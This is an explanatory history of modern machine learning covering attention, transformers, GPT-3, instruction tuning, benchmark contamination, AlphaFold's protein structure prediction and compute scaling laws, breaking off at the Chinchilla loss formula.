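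Until about 2014, the standard translation systems worked phrase by phrase and consisted of many small parts that engineers tuned separately. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used two recurrent networks instead. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. The first network processed the English sentence. The second generated the French translation, and its only information about the English sentence was the first network's final state, 8,000 numbers.

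Researchers usually score machine translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of their short word sequences also appear in a human translation. Five of these networks together scored 34.8 on a standard English–French test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system of any kind. Training took about ten days on eight graphics cards.

The state has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck. They trained a smaller pair of networks of the same kind, and the scores fell steeply as sentences got longer. One long test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a health care worker. The French translation began correctly but replaced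 his status as a health care worker with his state of health.

The solution was attention. The first network keeps a separate list of numbers for each English word. Before writing each French word, the second network gives every English word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists. Gradient descent sets the parameters that produce the weights, so nobody has to mark which words correspond. For "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" to write "zone", then moved back one word at a time to write "économique européenne". To translate "the" in "the man", it gave weight to both words, because the French article depends on the noun.

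With attention, the BLEU score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 and no longer fell on long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues also handled long sentences well, without attention. Their network had a much larger state, and they fed in the English words in reverse order, which put the start of the English sentence next to the start of the French one. Reversing the words alone raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. So a fixed-length summary could work if it was large enough and the network was trained in the right way. Attention was the more general solution, because it stores more information for longer sentences.

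Neural translation soon became a commercial product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the neural system's translations than in those from Google's phrase-based system on several popular language pairs.

### The transformer

A recurrent network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, so this waiting wastes much of their speed. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. They called the result the transformer.

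In a transformer, the words of a text attend to each other. The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three sets of parameters, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. To decide how much one word should draw on another, it compares the first word's query with the second word's key. The value is the information that passes between them. The whole calculation is

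attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores for each word into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Take the sentence "Anna hurt herself", and suppose that d is 4 and the query for "herself" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

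| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The new list for "herself" is the average of the three values, using these weights:

0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (7.1, 1.4)

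Most of it comes from "Anna", so later layers can use the fact that the two words refer to the same person. In a real network, gradient descent finds the numbers, and they rarely have such an obvious meaning.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. If the scores are very large, softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word and the slopes are close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes the parameters. The original transformer used lists of 64 numbers, so it divided by 8.

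Each layer runs eight of these calculations side by side, with different parameters, so that one can link pronouns to names while another links verbs to their objects. An ordinary layer then processes each word separately. Both steps have residual connections, as in ResNet. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so it would give each word the same result in "Anna hurt Ben" as in "Ben hurt Anna". The network therefore adds numbers to each word's list that encode its position.

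A chip can calculate all the rows of these tables at once, and the number of steps it must do in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the text. But the number of scores grows with the square of the length, from 9 for three words to a million for a thousand words.

The larger of two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several networks that took more than three times as much computing to train. The transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics cards, and a smaller version that also beat all earlier systems trained in twelve hours. For English–French, Vaswani and colleagues give a score of 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The lower score would put the transformer slightly behind the best combination of networks, which scored 41.3 but used about fifty times as much computing to train.

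### Training on unlabelled text

The German system learned from 4.5 million sentences with their translations. Plain text is far more plentiful, and a language model can learn from it by predicting the next token. Learning to predict text from the web can teach a model many tasks, because the web contains examples of them. Knowing some geography helps a model continue "The capital of Peru is", and being able to add helps it continue "48 plus 76 is". Some pages contain questions followed by answers, or sentences followed by translations.

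The transformer is well suited to this training because it can predict every token of a passage in one forward pass. For each prediction, the model must give zero weight to the token being predicted and those after it, since otherwise it could copy the answer from the passage.

BERT, a Google model, used a variation on next-word prediction. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The text was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source.

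Without further training, BERT could do little more than these two exercises. Devlin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, which means that they continued its training on a smaller set of between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples. This took at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips. On GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for an earlier OpenAI model called GPT. The improvement was especially large on tasks with few labelled examples. So BERT had learned much of what it needed from unlabelled text, but every new task still required its own labelled dataset.

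OpenAI tried to do without those datasets. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave it a passage followed by questions and let it continue the text. On CoQA, a reading test, it scored 55 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, matching or beating three of four older systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 examples. The result was surprising, but a year later the best fine-tuned system scored more than 35 points higher.

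GPT-2 also wrote paragraphs that made sense. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use of the full model. It released the full model later that year.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had nearly the same design. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered copy of the public web. The short formula gives the training compute:

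6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. That is about 590 times as many as the larger version of BERT took, and nearly 700,000 times as many as AlexNet. Five years later, Apertus took about 20 times as many as GPT-3.

The main discovery was how well GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its input, the prompt. Suppose somebody types

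```
cold = hot
tall = short
early =
```

The most likely continuation is "late", because the first two lines follow a pattern of opposites. This method, called few-shot prompting, changes no parameters. The model performs the task only because the examples make the right answer the most likely next word. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. They also tried giving it one example, or only an instruction.

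| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The TriviaQA result is impressive because the earlier system had trained on such questions and could search 21 million documents for the answer, while GPT-3 could use only what its parameters had retained. On WiC, however, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, which gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well. They suggested that GPT-3 was bad at comparing two sentences because it reads only from left to right. BERT, which uses the words both before and after each word, got 69.6% after fine-tuning.

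GPT-3's arithmetic was also uneven. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit sum right, but only 80% of three-digit sums, about a quarter of four-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit sums. The next smaller model in the family, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

GPT-2 mostly lacked few-shot ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers found it remarkable that this ability had come merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected still larger models to do better. That expectation rested partly on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute.

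### Following instructions

GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, which often wasn't what the user wanted. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. Users had to find a prompt whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 further to solve this problem. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used their work in three steps:

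1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts such as requests for a story or a summary. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these responses.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. Training then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of learning from scores is called reinforcement learning.

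The reward model learns from rankings to give each response a score that gradient descent can use. If it scores two responses r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. If the contractor prefers the second response, training raises r₂ relative to r₁.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in several sizes. The contractors preferred answers from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared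 with 41% for GPT-3.

Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had written or ranked training examples. A serious limitation is that the prompts were mostly in English and came largely from OpenAI's own customers, so the study can't show how well the method suits everybody else. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the extra training lowered scores on some standard benchmarks. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the third step. The models still invented facts and often accepted questions with false premises.

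OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained ChatGPT's model, a successor to GPT-3, in much the same way as InstructGPT, but also on conversations. Programmers could already pay to use similar models, but ChatGPT let anybody with a web browser ask for what they wanted in ordinary language and then ask for changes.

### Do language models understand what they write?

A common objection is that language models reproduce patterns in text without understanding it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, since meaning connects words to things outside the text. In a well-known thought experiment, they imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but if an islander asks how to fight off a bear using some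 sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. They acknowledged that a model with no experience of the physical world lacks a great deal of context, and they expected pure text prediction to reach a limit eventually.

GPT-3 did more than repeat text from its training data. It correctly answered 80% of the 2,000 three-digit additions in a test by Brown and colleagues, who found only 17 of them when they searched the data. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the sums rather than recalling the answers. When given words with punctuation inserted between the letters, it recovered 8% of them from an instruction alone and 67% after seeing examples. It could almost never restore a reversed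 word, though this may be partly because it receives text in chunks of several letters.

These results don't establish whether the examples in GPT-3's prompts taught it something new or only showed it which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task, and that the ability to translate, for example, must have come from training.

The disagreement is partly about the word "understanding". If it means being able to solve new problems of some kind, it comes in degrees and tests can measure it. In this sense, GPT-3 understood three-digit addition fairly well and five-digit addition hardly at all. Understanding can also mean knowing from experience what words refer to, which no written test could establish. Bender and Koller's argument is weaker against newer models that train on images and sound as well as text. The first meaning is more useful for judging what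 a system can do.

### Did the models see the test questions?

GPT-3 learned from much of the public web, where many benchmark problems also appear. Brown and colleagues tried to remove these problems before training, but a bug left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again.

After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers checked whether test questions had leaked into its training data. They flagged any question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with a training document. In a quarter of the benchmarks, this flagged more than half of the questions. When they rescored GPT-3 on only the unflagged questions, most scores barely changed. On TriviaQA, it got 71.3% of the unflagged questions right and 70.8% of the flagged ones. Many matches were harmless because the training data contained the passage a question was about but not the question or its answer.

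One exception was the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The training data included 132 of its problems, and GPT-3's score fell by about 3% when only the other problems were counted. Several language modelling tests were almost entirely in the training data, so the team didn't report results on them.

This is fairly good evidence that leaked answers did not produce GPT-3's main results. But the method detects only identical wording, so it would miss paraphrased or translated questions. The unflagged questions may also have been easier than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect, although Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely across so many tests. The safest remedy is to write new questions and keep them private.

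### Language systems in late 2026

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can now write and run programs, work with images and carry out long tasks using other software. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. Progress in mathematics has been especially fast. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version. Results are weaker on open-ended work, which is harder to score. For *Can AI agents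 conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting studies.

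## How did machine learning come to predict protein structures?

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. DeepMind is a London AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, the mechanism at the centre of GPT-3. Training it took little computing compared with large language models, but required measurements that experimental scientists had collected over decades.

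### Why protein structures are hard to measure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. For example, myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. Oxygen can attach to the iron and come off when the muscle needs it.

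A protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is easy to find because the gene determines it and genes are cheap to read. The shape is much harder to find. In X-ray crystallography, the traditional method, a scientist purifies the protein, finds conditions in which it forms a crystal, and uses the way the crystal scatters X-rays to work out where the atoms are. Some proteins never form a usable crystal. A newer method, cryo-electron microscopy, instead takes images of many frozen copies of the molecule.

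Determining the structure of one protein takes months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew billions of protein sequences.

### A blind test

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Every two years, the organisers collect sequences from laboratories that have solved a structure but not yet published it, or are about to solve one. Entrants typically have three weeks to send in predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. Because the structures are not yet public, they can't leak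 into the training data as GPT-3's test questions did.

The main score is GDT, the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. The scorer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its measured position:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 55% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 330 / 4, or 82.5. A prediction that scores a little under 60 usually has the right overall shape, and one above 80 is correct in most details.

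Predictions improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and the difficult proteins remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*.

### What related sequences reveal

One way to predict a structure is to simulate the physical forces between the atoms. This takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins, and the models of the forces are not accurate enough. The more successful approach used evolution. Different species often have versions of the same protein, with different sequences but much the same shape. Here is an invented example, with one letter for each amino acid:

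```
Position    1  2  3  4  5  6  7

Species A   G  K  L  A  T  E  V
Species B   G  K  L  S  T  E  V
Species C   G  E  L  A  T  K  V
Species D   G  E  I  A  T  K  V
```

Positions 2 and 6 change together. K has a positive charge and E a negative one, so they attract each other when they are close. A mutation from K to E at position 2 would put two negative charges side by side and make the protein less stable. A second mutation, from E to K at position 6, would restore the attraction. Across hundreds of sequences, such patterns suggest which positions are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

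The evidence is noisy. Related species share many mutations because they inherited them from the same ancestor, and two positions can also change together because both touch a third.

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold 1, which treated the statistics from the alignment (the table of related sequences) much like an image. A convolutional network turned them into a table of distances between positions, and a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted those distances. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives it a total z-score of 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. A z-score measures how many standard deviations an entry is above the average entry. AlphaFold 1 was clearly the best system, but its predictions were well short of laboratory accuracy.

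### How AlphaFold 2 works

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced this design with one network that goes from sequences to the positions of atoms.

The program first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. The project's researchers built and publicly released one of these databases, which covers 2.2 billion sequences, including many from soil and seawater. If the search finds similar proteins with known structures, the program can use a few of those structures too.

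The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The pair table has a cell for every pair of positions and stores information about how the two lie relative to each other. Each cell in both tables contains a list of numbers, like the list a transformer uses for each word.

Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates both tables. If positions 2 and 6 vary together in the alignment table, a block can record this in the pair table's cell for 2 and 6. The pair table in turn adjusts the attention weights in the alignment table, so an estimate of which positions are close affects how the network compares the sequences.

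The entries in the pair table also have to be consistent with each other. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 4 Å from C, then A can't be more than 9 Å from C. Each block therefore updates the cell for A and C using the cells for A and B and for B and C, repeating this with every other position as B. This makes the geometry easier for the network to learn but doesn't force the network to obey it.

Next, the structure module converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and several rounds of attention move and turn them. The chain can break during this process, so the module can correct one part without moving the rest. It also estimates the accuracy of the prediction for each amino acid, from 0 to 100.

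The program then feeds the results back into the network, so that each prediction goes through the 48 blocks four times. To see how predictions developed, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules that produced a shape after every block. The predicted shape of a protein called LmrP was final within the first few blocks. The prediction for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, changed several times and took almost all the blocks to reach its final shape.

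The labelled training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they solve. The loss measured how far the predicted atoms were from their true positions. The team also hid some letters in the alignments and trained the network to restore them, as in BERT. Then they used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimentally solved structures. This improved accuracy considerably.

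### The 2020 results

AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4, which is in the range of experimental structures, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method, on a measure that leaves out the worst 5% of each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports a total z-score of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington.

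The entries were anonymous during the assessment, and the results looked suspiciously good. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Another group in the discussion had X-ray data for a protein from a microbe's membrane but had been unable to work out its structure, so nobody could have copied it. AlphaFold 2's prediction gave the group the starting point it needed to solve the structure. The prediction scored about 80, against 55 for the next best.

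The predictions were also accurate for proteins outside the contest. The median error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after the training data ended and that had no close match in that data. John Moult, a founder of CASP, concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

### Cheap computing and expensive data

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours. Training the Swiss language model Apertus took around 6 million hours on much faster chips. The full cost of the protein network was several times that of one run, because Jumper's team trained five versions of the final network, plus the network that produced the extra examples, and must have run many experiments before that. That was still a small expense for a company like Google.

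The data was far more expensive. Even at six months each, the 100,000 known structures would have taken 50,000 years of laboratory work, and governments paid for much of it. In *Starting at Go*, an essay on a medical prize for AlphaFold, Rothman (2023) likewise credits decades of experimental work, along with the statistical methods that others had developed.

The sequence databases mattered too. When Jumper and colleagues removed the two large collections of sequences from environmental samples, the average GDT on the contest proteins fell by 6.1 points. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that general-purpose coding agents could also predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without them.

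DeepMind's other large contribution was its staff, who made up 33 of the paper's 34 authors. DeepMind has not said what the project cost, but the salaries of so many specialists over several years probably cost more than the final training runs. University groups had the same public data and could have rented the chips, but they would have found it much harder to pay that many engineers and researchers to work on one system.

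### What AlphaFold 2 cannot predict

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one shape. Its training favours the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, even if the protein takes several.

Other stretches of protein have no fixed shape. In these disordered regions, AlphaFold 2 tends to produce loose loops with low confidence scores. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021). Laboratories had by then determined the structure of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold 2's confident predictions covered 58%. Much of the rest is probably disordered, so it has no single structure to predict.

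AlphaFold 2 also predicts the effects of single mutations poorly. Changing one of a protein's 300 amino acids leaves the alignment almost the same, so the predicted shape barely changes, even though such a change can prevent the real protein from folding properly and cause disease. The Protein Data Bank has few examples of misfolded proteins because they are hard to crystallise.

AlphaFold 2 also does not explain how a protein folds. The intermediate shapes it produces are not stages of real folding, because the pieces of the chain float freely and the chain can break. Biologists still need other methods to study how proteins fold and why they sometimes misfold.

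Accuracy also falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences or when the protein gets its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### Who can use the models?

After AlphaFold 1 won in 2018, Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a researcher at Harvard, described a "broad sense of existential angst" among academics in the field. They worried that companies would do the best research from then on and share little of it.

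At first DeepMind shared a great deal. In 2021 it published AlphaFold 2's code and parameters and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions. The database grew to over 200 million structures the following year. In 2026 its maintainers added almost two million predictions of protein complexes, which are groups of joined proteins (The Scientist, *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

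AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so this ability made the model commercially valuable. DeepMind initially kept the parameters secret and let scientists use the model only through a website. It now lets them download the parameters for some non-commercial uses, "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion". Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans for drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Hassabis also runs. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes this as an example of what the academics had feared.

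But DeepMind had published the method, and most of the training data was public, so others could build similar models. Two families, Boltz and Chai, soon followed, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16*. The early versions, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, were not quite as good as AlphaFold 3. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 was better than both at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, although its accuracy dropped on complexes unlike those in its training data.

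OpenFold, a project that AlQuraishi co-founded in 2021, needed millions of dollars' worth of computing. Drug companies paid for it because they did not want to depend on Google. They get early access to the models and some say in what the project works on. OpenFold then releases the models, code and training data to everybody.

The same companies have data that nobody else can use. The Protein Data Bank may contain only about 10,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules, and drug companies hold many more. Five of them helped to train a version of OpenFold3 on 20,167 confidential structures, Inc. Russia reports. Each company trained the model on its own computers and shared only the changes to the parameters. The resulting model predicted more than half of 1,056 test structures with high accuracy, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and 40% for Boltz-2. These results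 have not been peer reviewed, and outside scientists can't test the model.

Isomorphic Labs has been even more secretive. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3, in a 27-page report that gives little idea of how to reproduce it, according to Scientific American. The company says IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on proteins and drug-like molecules that differ greatly from the training data, but other researchers can't check this without access to the model. By November 2026 Isomorphic had raised at least $7.7 billion but had not disclosed any drug in clinical trials, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*.

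Free alternatives have also kept improving. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organisation backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released the model ESMFold2 with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. A company can keep its newest model private, but so far this has not stopped others from building good models when the method and data were public. If the best future models depend on unpublished methods and confidential structures, they will be harder to copy.

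### CASP in 2024 and 2026

The 2024 contest showed little progress on single proteins, mostly because there was little room for improvement. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants found the right overall fold for all of them. The Yang lab, a university group, ranked above AlphaFold 3.

AlphaFold 3 predicted the structures of protein complexes slightly better than systems based on AlphaFold 2. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that this advantage disappeared when groups ran AlphaFold 2 a very large number of times and chose among the results. This approach helps groups with more computing power, but they still have to recognise which of their predictions is right.

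Complexes of antibodies and their targets remained difficult to predict because the two have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain no record of paired mutations. The most successful group on these complexes, kozakovvajda, got over 60% of them right. It relied mainly on docking, an older technique that tries many ways of fitting two shapes together, rather than AlphaFold, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. RNA structures were even harder to predict, and deep learning was usually no better at it than older methods. Both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

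The organisers therefore focused the 2026 contest on these weaknesses. CASP (2026) describes antibody complexes as a "major failure area" for deep learning. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 leads on standard tests of these complexes, though a leading model can still fail often.

A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome at the end of November, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes, according to a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result. Xinhua got its information from the supercomputer centre, so the report is the winners' own account of their results.

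## Why does more computing power produce better systems?

The largest known training run of 2025 took about a billion times as much computing as AlexNet's.

| System | Year | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Images | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | Speech | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 60 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Proteins | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 6,000 |
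| GPT-3 | 2020 | Language | 3.1 × 10²³ | 700,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General purpose | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 billion |

Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI. Its current list does not include Deep Speech 2, so that row gives an older estimate, which fits the statement by Amodei and colleagues that one run took tens of quintillions of operations. Runs larger than the one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, have probably taken place since, but most frontier developers no longer publish the numbers needed to estimate training compute. Without them, Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Two Epoch AI pages give figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that differ by a factor of three.

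Language models drove the growth in scale. AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 appeared in the same year, but training GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much computing. Grok 4 took more than 400 times as much as ESM3 (2024), the largest biology model on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nearly all were language models or general-purpose systems built on them, and the rest were video generators. One likely reason for the gap is that the web contains trillions of words to learn from, while measured protein structures are scarce.

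### Predicting the loss

Developers were willing to pay for large language models partly because they could predict the result. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute, each time keeping the other factors from limiting the model. The loss followed a power law in each case, meaning every tenfold increase multiplied the loss by the same number. That number was 0.84 for parameters, 0.80 for text and 0.89 for compute used as efficiently as possible. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold increase. The network's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or fewer wide ones, made little difference.

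Researchers still disagree about why the curve is so regular. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that predicting text takes a vast number of separate skills and facts, a few of them useful in almost every sentence and most only rarely. A network learns the common ones first. A larger network has room for rarer ones, and a larger dataset has enough examples of them, but each new skill or fact helps predict fewer tokens than the one before.

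### Larger models or more text?

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size mattered more. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this advice, as it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

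Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Medium-sized models had the lowest loss for their budget, because smaller ones lacked capacity and larger ones used up the budget after too little text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both grew by a factor of roughly 3.2, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

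To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on nearly five times as much text. It answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on how Kaplan's team set the size of the steps in gradient descent. A training program usually shrinks the steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team planned most runs for the same length and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, when the steps were still large. This made short training look worse than it was.

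That explanation seems to have been mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time until it matched Hoffmann's. Three changes closed the gap: counting the computing done by the network's last layer, shortening the period of small steps at the start of a run, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size. Shrinking the steps to suit the length of each run was not essential.

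### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

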